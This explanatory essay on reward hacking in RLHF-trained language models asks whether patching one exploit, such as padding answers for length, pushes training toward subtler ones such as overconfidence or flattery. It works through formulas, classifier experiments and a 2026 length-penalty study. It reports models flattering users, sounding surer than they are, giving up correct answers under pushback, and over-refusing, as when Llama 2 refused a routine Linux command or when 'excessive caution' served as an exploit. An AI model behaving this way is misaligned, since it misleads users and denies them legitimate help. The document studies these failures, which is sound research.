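# Whether patching visible exploits in preference-trained language models pushes optimization toward subtler ones

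## How training on human preferences produces exploits, and what counts as a patch

In preference training, people, or AI models standing in for them, pick the better of two answers to the same request. Training then pushes the language model toward the kind of answer they tend to pick. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference training suits qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as clarity, tact or helpfulness.

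Training on human preferences rewards whatever wins comparisons, even when it isn't what the developers want. Preference-trained models have become long-winded, flattered their users and broken simple replies into bulleted lists. These are exploits, features of answers that raise the score without raising true quality, meaning what the developers want from an answer. Developers respond with patches, changes that each target one known exploit. A patch may remove the exploit, but it may also move the optimization pressure onto another feature, possibly one that is harder to see.

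### From comparisons to a trained model

In *Lecture 2* of a public course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of an annotator comparing two answers to a request for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer cites Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says the color comes from light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first. Developers collect many such judgments because comparing two answers is much easier than writing a good one. However, the judgments are only relative, so the preferred answer can still be wrong.

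A second model, the reward model, turns the verdicts into scores. It is usually a language model with an extra output that gives one number per answer. The standard recipe assumes a simple link, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, between two scores and the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted chances fit the recorded verdicts as closely as possible. The verdicts don't include reasons, and Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that a single number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and the annotator's own taste.

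The last step trains the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a way of producing answers. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model, so that the policy maximizes

average score − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

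KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they began, and β sets how heavily the formula penalizes that movement. The best possible policy under this formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher. With β at 1, the higher-scoring answer gets 73 percent of their combined probability. A smaller β means harder optimization, so with β at 0.5 that share rises to 88 percent.

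Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that many recent recipes for reasoning and agent models, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the KL penalty. Much of that training relies on rewards that a program can verify, which is possible for the correctness of a mathematical answer but not for tact or balance. Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to exploitation than reward models.

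Best-of-N selection optimizes against a reward model without any training, by drawing N answers to a prompt, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. Finding out what a reward model overrates this way takes little compute, since the overrated feature turns up in the winning answers. The method also stays fairly close to the starting model, with a KL divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for 16 draws and 5.9 for a thousand.

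Too much optimization against a reward model can make answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. The researchers had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimized policies against the small models while tracking the large one's score. That score rose and then fell, even as the small models' scores kept climbing. For best-of-N selection, it followed the curve d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), after which further selection lowers the large model's score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) fits a newer law to the same plateau or decline, using a 70-billion-parameter model as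 judge.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but did not make answers better at any given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. The penalty holds back useful changes along with harmful ones and does not target a particular exploit, so it does not count as a patch.

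### How length comes to count

Longer answers are often better. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for concise, ordinary and detailed answers, then had GPT-4 judge them. The detailed answers won most often and the concise ones least. But when the researchers pasted an answer three times over, which added length without adding information, it won less often than the original. They attribute this to the repetition making the answer less consistent. They conclude that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

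A reward model learns only from annotators' verdicts. If annotators choose the longer answer more often than not, giving some credit for length improves the model's predictions, so training will teach it to do that. The model may then reward a padded answer for its length, even though annotators meant to reward completeness.

Training can turn a mild preference in the data, such as one for lists, into a strong one. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of widely used reward models. When only one of the two answers had list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time. A reward model with no other information about the answers would best fit those choices by scoring the list 0.64 points higher. Under the formula for the best policy, with β at 0.05, the setting Lambert gives for one current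 open training codebase, that lead favours the list by more than 300,000 to one over an otherwise equal answer. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but a roughly two-to-one preference among annotators can still produce a policy that almost always uses lists.

To isolate such features, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers so that the two in a pair differed mainly in length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, the added feature correlated at +0.36 with reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. The reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15 percent of the time on lists, so a liking for lists may be partly what people want.

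Much of the reward gained in preference training can come from longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets. On the first, which had long answers to general questions, the mean answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces). When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2 percent of the gain in reward remained. The figure was 27 percent for a dialogue dataset and 53 percent for technical questions. They also trained models without the reward model, rewarding them only for approaching a target length. On the general questions, the result beat the starting model in 56 percent of comparisons, against 58 percent for ordinary training. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, as the researchers note. Yet picking the longest of eight answers from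 the starting model won only 48 percent of comparisons, so training for length must have changed something besides length.

### Where a patch can go

Developers can intervene at five places, and the earliest is the preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer showed a given feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add it. Further training on these pairs taught reward models to associate the feature with losing answers. On average, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and their accuracy on a general benchmark held steady.

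Developers can also patch the reward model after training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses probes, simple detectors that read a feature from a model's internal activity so that developers can subtract that feature's contribution from the score. Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and change the reward formula around it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used the simplest kind of length penalty, subtracting a fixed number of points for every hundred tokens in an answer.

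Filters change which examples the model trains on. Singhal and colleagues replaced every answer above a length limit with others from the same batch. On the general questions, this cut the mean answer length from 230 to 127 tokens. On the other two datasets, the reward never rose, so training failed.

The last kind of patch, and the quickest to make, is a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. After OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he said were the prompts from before and after. Goldman (2025) quotes both in the Fortune article *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. The old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". This kind of patch doesn't change the reward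 or the trained model.

### Four outcomes and a dispute

Suppose a developer adds a length penalty and trains again. If the padding disappears, no other exploit grows and quality rises, the patch has removed the exploit. If answers get shorter but the policy makes up the lost score another way, such as by sounding overconfident, the patch has displaced it. Lamparth and colleagues, who define these outcomes formally, call displacement "reward bias substitution". If the penalty cuts explanations that readers needed, so that quality falls without any new exploit, the patch has overcorrected. If the policy writes much as before, the patch has had no effect. Removal, displacement and overcorrection all make answers shorter, so a developer cannot distinguish them by answer length alone.

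One patch that Singhal and colleagues tried came close to two of these outcomes, one on each of two datasets, at least in the reward model. They balanced the comparisons so that longer answers were no longer preferred more often. On the general questions, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's agreement with the annotators' choices also fell, from 61.5 percent to 52.6 percent, barely better than chance. Some of that loss was to be expected, since the annotators themselves tended to favor longer answers. On the dialogue data, the correlation hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62, and accuracy still dropped by seven percentage points.

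Developers patch models in rounds, and people disagree about the long-run result. Optimists expect users and testers to notice the failures that matter and developers to fix them, so that each version improves on the last. In 2023, for example, Meta's Llama 2 Chat refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine computing task, because ending a life would be unethical. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, calls such refusals that year's most-memed failure and adds that the story faded very fast. Bharadwaj and colleagues also judge targeted correction of reward models largely effective. But refusals like Llama's are easy to notice, and other failures are less visible. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes wordiness and formatting habits as easier to detect and mitigate than sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which developers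 often don't think to address in their instructions to annotators.

The opposing view is that each fix selects for whatever the checkers miss. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Goldman's May 2025 article, said that telling a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Lamparth and colleagues make the general claim that "removing a feature from the reward does not remove the pressure to exploit it". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), also argues that ad hoc patches are insufficient because any single score must discard much of what people value and so will always leave something to exploit.

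Adler offered this as a conjecture, without measurements. It can come true only if subtle flattery still scores higher than an honest answer after the fix and training can produce it. The hopeful view is right only if one of those conditions fails or the checkers catch the subtle flattery in the next round.

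## Why removing one exploit may strengthen another: the argument and a worked example

Adler's worry that an instruction not to flatter may teach a model to flatter less obviously is a case of an older, more general problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, called it the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, describes an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. Its programmers notice it planning to give people heroin, so they add a penalty for that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalize every banned drug, and it starts looking for a new one. After more penalties, it considers paying people to administer the heroin, then running an advertising campaign to make people take it voluntarily. The AI keeps finding plans that differ just enough to escape the penalties, because whatever made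 heroin score well makes similar plans score well too.

According to the entry, this pattern should appear under three conditions. First, the AI must be searching for whatever satisfies a goal, so that blocking one option leads it to similar ones. Second, the options must be too varied to list. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet this condition, because a programmer who forbids the center square can check all the others and confirm that none serves the same purpose. Third, the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess programmers have one, because the rules define a win, so they don't have to patch bad moves one at a time.

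Preference training roughly meets all three conditions. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers, there are countless ways to phrase an answer, and the reward model only approximates true quality. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward model's score gives the system a goal minus an improvised penalty to maximize. One commenter on the entry, apparently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, doubted that anyone would build such a system, because the design looked doomed. According to the reply on the page, the disagreement was instead about whether advanced systems will maximize anything over a rich space of options. For language models this is a matter of degree, since the KL penalty and the length of training both limit the search.

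*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991) models a similar problem in the workplace, where an employee divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. If effort on one task makes effort on another harder, perhaps because both take time from the same day, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one, as when teachers whose pay depends on test scores neglect whatever the test leaves out. But if work on one task makes the other easier, the same bonus increases effort on both.

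Patching an exploit is like cutting an employee's bonus for one task. If the tasks compete for effort, the employee will put more into the others that still earn a bonus, but if they support each other, the employee will do less of everything. The multitask model therefore predicts that a patch will strengthen other exploits only for some combinations of features.

### Image classifiers with two shortcuts

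The best-known experimental evidence comes from image recognition, where a shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training pictures but not elsewhere. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built a set of pictures with two shortcuts. The task was to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks. They pasted each vehicle onto a city or country background and put an object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each matched the vehicle in 95 percent of pictures, so both were wrong in only 0.25 percent.

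An ordinary classifier scored 97.6 percent on pictures with the same mix as the training set. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower when only the object was misleading, and 69.2 points lower when both were.

The researchers then tried four established methods for removing a shortcut, applying each one to either the background shortcut or the object shortcut. In all eight combinations, the drop in accuracy due to the targeted shortcut shrank or disappeared, while the drop due to the other shortcut grew by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. In the most extreme case, a method that balances the training data removed the object shortcut entirely, but the drop due to misleading backgrounds rose from 15.4 to 60.2 points. The classifier then got only about a third of those pictures right, when random guessing would get half.

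Some results from the same experiments favor patching. When both cues were misleading, the drop in accuracy shrank in all eight combinations, from about 69 points to between 25 and 65. When the researchers named both shortcuts, all four methods reduced both drops, though overall accuracy fell to between 71 and 92 percent. Li and colleagues did better with their own method, which trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture and combines the layers' outputs. It cut the drops to 2.1 points for backgrounds, 2.7 for objects and 5.9 for both, and kept overall accuracy at 96.7 percent. However, it works only on shortcuts developers already know about.

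The effect was weaker on ordinary photographs. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet carry a watermark, and classifiers learn to associate the two. Adding a watermark to test pictures raised accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points for a standard classifier, and by 36 after training meant to reduce reliance on texture. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so the six-point difference is three pictures.

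*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains how one drop can grow while the worst case improves. In its simplified model, a classifier adds up evidence from the real signal and from each shortcut, like votes. Suppose the vehicle has 3 votes, the background 4 and the object 2. If only the background is misleading, the right answer wins 5 to 4, thanks to the object. If a patch removes the object's votes, the right answer loses 4 to 3, so the classifier now fails on these pictures although the background has no more votes than before. If both cues are misleading, the right answer loses 6 to 3 before the patch and only 4 to 3 after it.

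In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst-affected group of pictures. A developer doesn't have to remove every shortcut. In the example, removing the background alone is enough, because the vehicle's 3 votes then beat the object's 2.

Experiments with real networks mostly fit this account. Alavi trained classifiers on photographs of birds in which both the background and a watermark served as shortcuts. Scrambling the backgrounds during training raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5 to 93.4 percent, but lowered it from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. The loss was much larger for pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts. Removing four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 percentage points on pictures where only the remaining four were misleading.

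Li's result therefore doesn't prove that the second shortcut gained weight, because the first shortcut may simply have stopped offsetting it. The comparison with language models is also incomplete. A language model writes its own answers, so it can produce more of a feature even when the reward for that feature stays the same, while a classifier only sorts the pictures it is given.

### A worked example with length and confidence

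Suppose answers differ only in length and in how confident they sound. Measure both in standard deviations from the starting model's average, so each begins with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let r be the correlation between them in the starting model's answers, and assume both are normally distributed. The reward model gives 2 points per unit of length and 1 point per unit of confidence, but neither feature adds true quality.

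With β, the strength of the KL penalty, set to 1, the best possible policy shifts the averages and leaves the spread alone. The new averages are Σc, where c = (2, 1) holds the reward weights and Σ is the matrix of variances and correlations. Written out:

average length = 2 + r × 1

average confidence = 1 + r × 2

Each feature moves by its own weight plus r times the weight of the other, because rewarding one feature also moves features correlated with it. If a patch sets the weight on length to zero, average length becomes r and average confidence becomes 1. The table gives each result as (length, confidence).

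| Correlation r | Before the patch | After, with the same KL strength | After, at the same distance from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (1.50, 0.00) | (−0.50, 1.00) | (−0.87, 1.73) |
| 0 | (2.00, 1.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | (0.00, 2.24) |
| +0.5 | (2.50, 2.00) | (0.50, 1.00) | (1.32, 2.65) |

A negative correlation is plausible because hedges and caveats take up words, so longer answers may sound less sure. At r = −0.5, the reward for length was holding confidence down. The patch removes that effect, so confidence rises from 0 to 1 although its weight hasn't changed. At r = +0.5, the reward for length was pulling confidence up, so the same patch reduces both length and confidence. Lamparth and colleagues derive the general rule that, in examples of this kind, removing a weight a from one feature changes the average of the other by −r × a/β.

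Their formal definition of substitution counts any change in the untargeted feature, up or down, as long as true quality does not rise. In two simulated cases that they classify as substitution, the features correlate at +0.5 and the untargeted one decreases, which is not displacement in the ordinary sense.

Researchers can measure the sign of the correlation. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts whose posters other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the post, so a length penalty on such answers might favor sycophancy. But when the researchers asked only for a verdict on who was at fault, they found no reliable link with length, so the correlation can depend on how they measure sycophancy. In the team's training experiment, a length penalty left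 a model more confident, which fits the case of a negative correlation.

The example has the same structure as the employee's problem. Moving the averages to length L and confidence C costs the policy, in KL divergence,

(L² − 2rLC + C²) / (2(1 − r²))

When r is negative, the middle term is positive for a policy that increases both length and confidence, so increasing one raises the penalty for increasing the other. When r is positive, increasing one lowers that penalty.

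### Holding the distance fixed

If the strength of the KL penalty stays the same, the patch also reduces the total amount of optimization. At r = +0.5, the policy's KL divergence from the starting model falls from 3.5 to 0.5. A developer might respond by weakening the penalty until the divergence returns to 3.5. This multiplies both averages by √7, the square root of the ratio between the two divergences, and gives about (1.32, 2.65). Average confidence is now higher than its original value of 2, even though the features are positively correlated.

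The same thing happens whenever the correlation is less than perfect. Confidence is the only feature still rewarded, so all of the policy's permitted movement goes toward increasing it.

The realistic comparison depends on the method. In best-of-N selection, the divergence depends only on N, so a patch leaves it unchanged. With 16 draws and r = +0.5, average confidence in the winning answers rises from 1.34 to 1.77 after the patch. Reinforcement learning with a fixed KL penalty is closer to the middle column of results. However, Lamparth and colleagues point out that training programs often divide scores by their spread, which restores some of the lost strength. They also define a version of the patch that rescales the corrected reward to its former size. In this example, that version gives exactly the fixed-distance results if the developers measure the size on the starting model's answers.

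Total pressure stays constant after a patch only if the training method or the developer keeps it constant. At r = +0.5 and a fixed KL strength, the patch removes six-sevenths of the divergence. A patch can also increase the divergence. If length had a weight of 0.5 instead of 2 and r were −0.5, the divergence would rise from 0.375 to 0.5, because the two rewards had partly offset each other before the patch.

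### Why a patch might hold

So far the policy could score only through exploits, but a useful reward model also rewards good answers. We now add true quality as a third feature, unrelated to the others and with a weight of 2, and keep r at +0.5. Before the patch, the averages for length, confidence and quality are (2.50, 2.00, 2.00). After it, at the same distance from the starting model, they are (0.74, 1.48, 2.97). Quality rises by almost half and confidence falls, because much of the movement freed by the patch goes into better answers.

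This works only if the reward model weighs quality more heavily than confidence. The weight on confidence is 1 in this setting, so confidence falls when the weight on quality is above 1 and rises when it is below. If length and confidence are unrelated, or move in opposite directions, confidence rises at a fixed distance however heavily the reward model weighs quality. Quality also rises, and Lamparth and colleagues call this mixed result contaminated success. A developer might reasonably accept it. A patch does more harm if longer answers tend to be better, because removing the reward for length is then an overcorrection that lowers quality at a fixed KL strength.

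Exploits may also share a cause. Annotators in a hurry may favor anything that looks thorough or sounds sure, so giving them more time could reduce the reward for both. In the three-feature example, removing length and halving the weight on confidence lowers average confidence to 0.80. This argument applies more to patches that improve annotators' judgments than to patches that subtract a known feature.

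Retraining can backfire, though, if developers keep the same judgments and only hide length from the reward model, because confidence then becomes a partial stand-in for length. In the two-feature example with r = +0.5, the confidence-only score that best predicts the old score gives confidence a weight of 2 instead of 1. At the same KL strength, average confidence then stays at 2, its value before the patch.

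A third reason is that training may stop before the policy finds the subtle exploit. Suppose that one answer in a million from the starting model uses a manipulative framing that scores 5 points more than the alternatives. With β at 1, the best possible policy still uses it less than once in 6,000 answers. With β at 0.5 the share is about 2 percent, and with β at 0.25 it is over 99 percent. Real training may not reach even these shares, since the policy can learn only from answers it produces. A run of a hundred thousand answers would probably never include the framing unless training had already made it more common.

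That protection weakens as training gets stronger or models become more capable. In Arbital's story, each penalty works until the AI becomes smart enough to find something new. A patch that works for one model might therefore fail for its successor, even if the reward model hasn't changed.

The remaining exploits tend to be subtler because developers patch the ones they see. These calculations don't account for that tendency. In the example, confidence grows because of its weight and its correlation with length, regardless of how easy it is to notice. If a policy has three exploits and developers remove the two obvious ones, only the hidden one remains, even if it has not grown. Users are better off in that case, but a list of the remaining faults would look the same as it would after displacement.

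### What each side should expect

If suppressing one exploit generally shifts optimization toward others, a length penalty should shorten answers while increasing another feature that the reward model overrates, without improving quality. Correcting a reward model for length should have a similar effect on the answers it selects, especially in best-of-N selection, where the distance from the original policy stays fixed. A model that has learned not to agree openly with users should still flatter them by praising them or accepting their framing. A filter that catches false statements should still allow a policy to mislead with true ones.

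Those who expect patches to hold predict that these other features will stay level or decline while quality improves. If exploits share a cause, training against one should also weaken others that developers didn't target. If limited optimization is what protects users, patches should hold under light training and start to fail as developers lower the KL penalty or draw more answers. To test that prediction, researchers must compare policies with and without the patch at several strengths of optimization. Lamparth and colleagues show that scores on a fixed set of answers aren't enough.

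## A length penalty that left a model overconfident

Length is a good place to test these predictions, because developers have penalized it for years and anyone can count tokens. Singhal and colleagues tried a penalty in 2023, after finding that longer answers explained most of the reward gained on two of their three datasets. They changed the reward model's score to

score + σ × (1 − length / N)

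where N is a length they did not want answers to exceed and σ is a running average of how widely the scores in a batch vary. An answer half as long as N gains half of σ, and an answer longer than N loses points.

With this penalty, training failed on the general and technical questions because the reward never rose. It worked better on the dialogue data, where the mean answer grew from 59 tokens to 72, compared with 94 in ordinary training, so the penalty prevented almost two-thirds of the growth in length. Language-model judges preferred the penalized model to the ordinarily trained one in 44 percent of comparisons. They preferred the starting model to the ordinarily trained one in 37 percent, so the penalized model kept about half of the improvement. Some of the lost improvement may only reflect the judges' preference for long answers.

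Singhal and colleagues also tried dividing the scores by their spread. On the general questions, this cut the mean answer length from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges still preferred the resulting model's answers to those from ordinary training in 49 percent of comparisons. On the other two datasets, quality fell more. The researchers tracked only length, reward and the judges' preferences, so they would have missed a rise in flattery or overconfidence.

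### Training with and without the penalty

Lamparth and colleagues looked for such side effects in 2026. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-following model from Meta, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. An open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored the answers, and the researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every hundred tokens. They trained four models at each penalty strength for 600 steps, each with a different random seed. All the runs had the same KL penalty and a cap of 256 tokens per answer.

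A penalty of eight points per hundred tokens is heavy. If one answer is 34 tokens shorter than the other, it gains 2.7 points, and under the Bradley-Terry formula a 2.7-point lead gives an answer a 94 percent chance of winning the comparison.

After training, the researchers measured answer length on new prompts and gave the models two knowledge tests of a thousand questions each. The first, MMLU, is multiple-choice. On the second, TriviaQA, the models answered in their own words, and the researchers also had them state the probability that each answer was right, which is called verbalized confidence. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked the TriviaQA answers against the reference answers.

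Two further measures compare confidence with accuracy. For calibration error, the researchers sort answers into ten bands by verbalized confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence gives no information about whether an answer is right. In the sycophancy test, the user pushes back after the model answers, and the researchers count how many right answers the model changes to wrong ones.

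| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean verbalized confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers that turned wrong after pushback | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

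The penalty shortened answers at both strengths. At the higher strength, the models also answered far fewer trivia questions correctly while claiming slightly more confidence, and their confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. All of these changes are statistically significant. Models trained without the penalty matched the starting model on accuracy and calibration, so preference training alone did not cause the harm. At the lower strength, the other changes were in the same direction, but they are at or near the limit of what four runs can detect.

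A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called this patch a success.

### Displacement or damage

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, their term for displacement that lowers true quality. They attribute it to reward models' tendency to score confident answers above hedged ones. With a length penalty added, dropping hedges raises the policy's reward both by making answers more confident and by shortening them, so the policy ends up sounding surer than it should.

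However, calibration worsened mostly because accuracy fell. Mean verbalized confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with the heavier penalty. Of that 0.19 increase, 0.15 came from lower accuracy and 0.04 from higher confidence. A model that got worse at trivia but kept stating the same probabilities would look almost as overconfident.

The penalty may therefore have damaged the answers directly. A model penalized for length might skip the sentence in which it would have recalled the relevant fact, or give an answer too short for the judge to accept. It might also decline to answer more often, which would count as an error, but Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals. The steady MMLU score shows that the models had not lost their knowledge in general. But an MMLU answer is a single letter, so the score can't rule out damage to longer answers.

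Experiments in mathematics show that shortening alone can do this kind of harm. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compared several length controls on models that reason step by step. A program checked the final answers, so sounding confident did not raise the reward. Training with ordinary GRPO gave 87.2 percent accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, with about 5,800 tokens per answer. An earlier method that penalizes correct answers for being longer than the group's average cut this to about 1,300 tokens, and accuracy fell to 60.5 percent. Those tokens were mostly working, and a 200-token chat reply contains much less of it, so the comparison shows only that such harm is possible.

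GRPO itself may make the damage more likely. Li and colleagues describe it as subtracting the group's average from each score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. When the reward model gives every answer in a group the same score, the division cancels the penalty's strength, so a small penalty pushes training toward shorter answers as strongly as a large one. Suppose four such answers are 100, 120, 140 and 160 tokens long. Their final values are about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, whether the penalty is 8 points per hundred tokens or 1.

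The details of the 2026 runs also fit an overcorrection. Training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps because of the 256-token cap, so there was little padding to remove. The lighter penalty brought the mean back to 188 tokens, close to the starting model's 192, and the heavier one cut it to 170. Accuracy fell by 0.04 with the lighter penalty and by another 0.11 with the heavier one. Length and confidence each changed by roughly the same amount in both steps, as the simple model with two correlated features predicts.

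The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain too. The 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52 under the heavier penalty and 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty. Both intervals are based on four runs and the same number of questions, so most of the extra width must come from differences between runs. Some of the penalized models probably lost much more accuracy than others.

Some evidence does favor displacement. Confidence rose, whereas a model that was merely failing more often might have been expected to become less confident. AUROC also fell, and a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself lower AUROC. The reward model also had other weaknesses a policy could exploit. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of it by Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one that wrote the survey of reward hacking). The audit rewrote answers without changing their length and found that the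 reward model favored 10 of 17 candidate features that a stronger judge disfavored, including invented supporting details. A policy that invents details could well do worse at trivia, but the unpenalized models had the same incentive and did not do worse.

Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's preference for confident answers drove the change. They suggest comparing answers to the same prompt and checking whether more confident ones score higher at equal length. Another check would be to train a policy on the length penalty alone, with no reward model. If trivia accuracy fell just as far, a preference for confidence would not be needed to explain the loss.

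The wording of the training answers also matters here. Lamparth and colleagues measured verbalized confidence, a number that the models gave in a quiz and that few ordinary prompts ask for. They treat an assertive tone as separate, and they did not measure whether the penalized models' everyday answers sounded more assertive or contained fewer hedges. They also did not ask judges whether the shorter answers were more helpful, and they used trivia accuracy as a proxy for true quality. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

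Under Lamparth and colleagues' definition, the label applies under either explanation, because an untargeted feature changed and quality fell. But the two explanations call for different fixes. If the penalty was too strong, the developer can weaken it. If the policy became overconfident because confidence was rewarded, weakening the penalty would only trade one exploit for the other, and the developer would also have to correct that reward.

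### The flattery that did not appear

Lamparth and colleagues had a reason to expect more sycophancy. In the Reddit answers they analyzed, those endorsing a poster at fault were about 125 characters shorter, with a 95 percent interval of 109 to 140. The answers came from data that Cheng, Lee and colleagues released with *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2026).

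A language-model judge had marked 39 percent of the answers as endorsements. Six of the eight models, which included versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, showed the pattern. Siding with someone may take fewer words than tactfully explaining what they did wrong.

At about four characters per token, 125 characters is roughly 30 tokens. The heavier penalty in the training experiment would have given such an answer an advantage of about 2.5 points. If the same link held for the trained model, the penalty should have made it more sycophantic.

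The length penalty did not significantly increase how often the models abandoned right answers after pushback, at least on the test that the researchers used. The rate went from 0.58 without a penalty to 0.65 and then 0.60 with one. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the starting model already gave way so often, at 0.65, that there was little room for an increase. This explanation isn't very convincing, because training without a penalty had lowered the rate to 0.58, which left room for it to at least climb back. However, the intervals extend about six points either side, so a modest increase could have gone undetected.

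The test also measured whether models abandon a correct fact under pressure, which is a different behavior from taking someone's side in a quarrel, and a model may do one without the other. Even within the Reddit data, the models' separate verdicts on who was at fault agreed with the endorsement labels on only 72 percent of answers, and those verdicts had no reliable link with length. The endorsement labels are more relevant because only they describe the text whose length the researchers counted. A direct test would give the penalized models the Reddit posts.

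Other findings are also mixed on how length relates to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which a policy trained to exploit either long-windedness or sycophancy also became worse on the other. On that evidence, a length penalty might reduce flattery. They also cite Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who trained models to be warmer and got shorter answers with more sycophancy. Flattery may accompany both padding and warmth, even though padding makes answers longer and the warmth training made them shorter. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a correlation between length and sycophancy in one dataset will have the same sign for another policy.

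### Caution that remained after a penalty

In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained larger models with a length penalty like the one Singhal and colleagues had used. They tracked how often GPT-4 preferred each policy to its starting model during training. Without restraints, the policies improved and then became much worse. With the length penalty, training was steadier, but the win rate still declined in the later stages. The researchers attributed this decline to exploits that length doesn't capture, such as excessive caution.

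This is weaker evidence than Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the optimization pressure freed by the penalty moved to a feature the penalty didn't target. Miao and colleagues give examples of the caution but do not report whether it was more common with the penalty than without, so the examples could also show an exploit that already existed and that the penalty didn't affect. Their training data also included comparisons about harmlessness, which may reward caution with or without the penalty.

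Miao and colleagues' other results suggest that the length penalty did more good than harm. They proposed a different restraint, based on the model's internal activity, and had GPT-4 compare it with the alternatives on four models and four test sets. In all 16 combinations, their method won less often against the length-penalized policy than against the unrestrained one. On Llama 3's answers to harmlessness prompts, for example, its win rate was 78 percent against the unrestrained policy and 52 percent against the penalized one. This comparison is indirect, but the penalized policies should not have done consistently better if increased caution had canceled the penalty's benefit.

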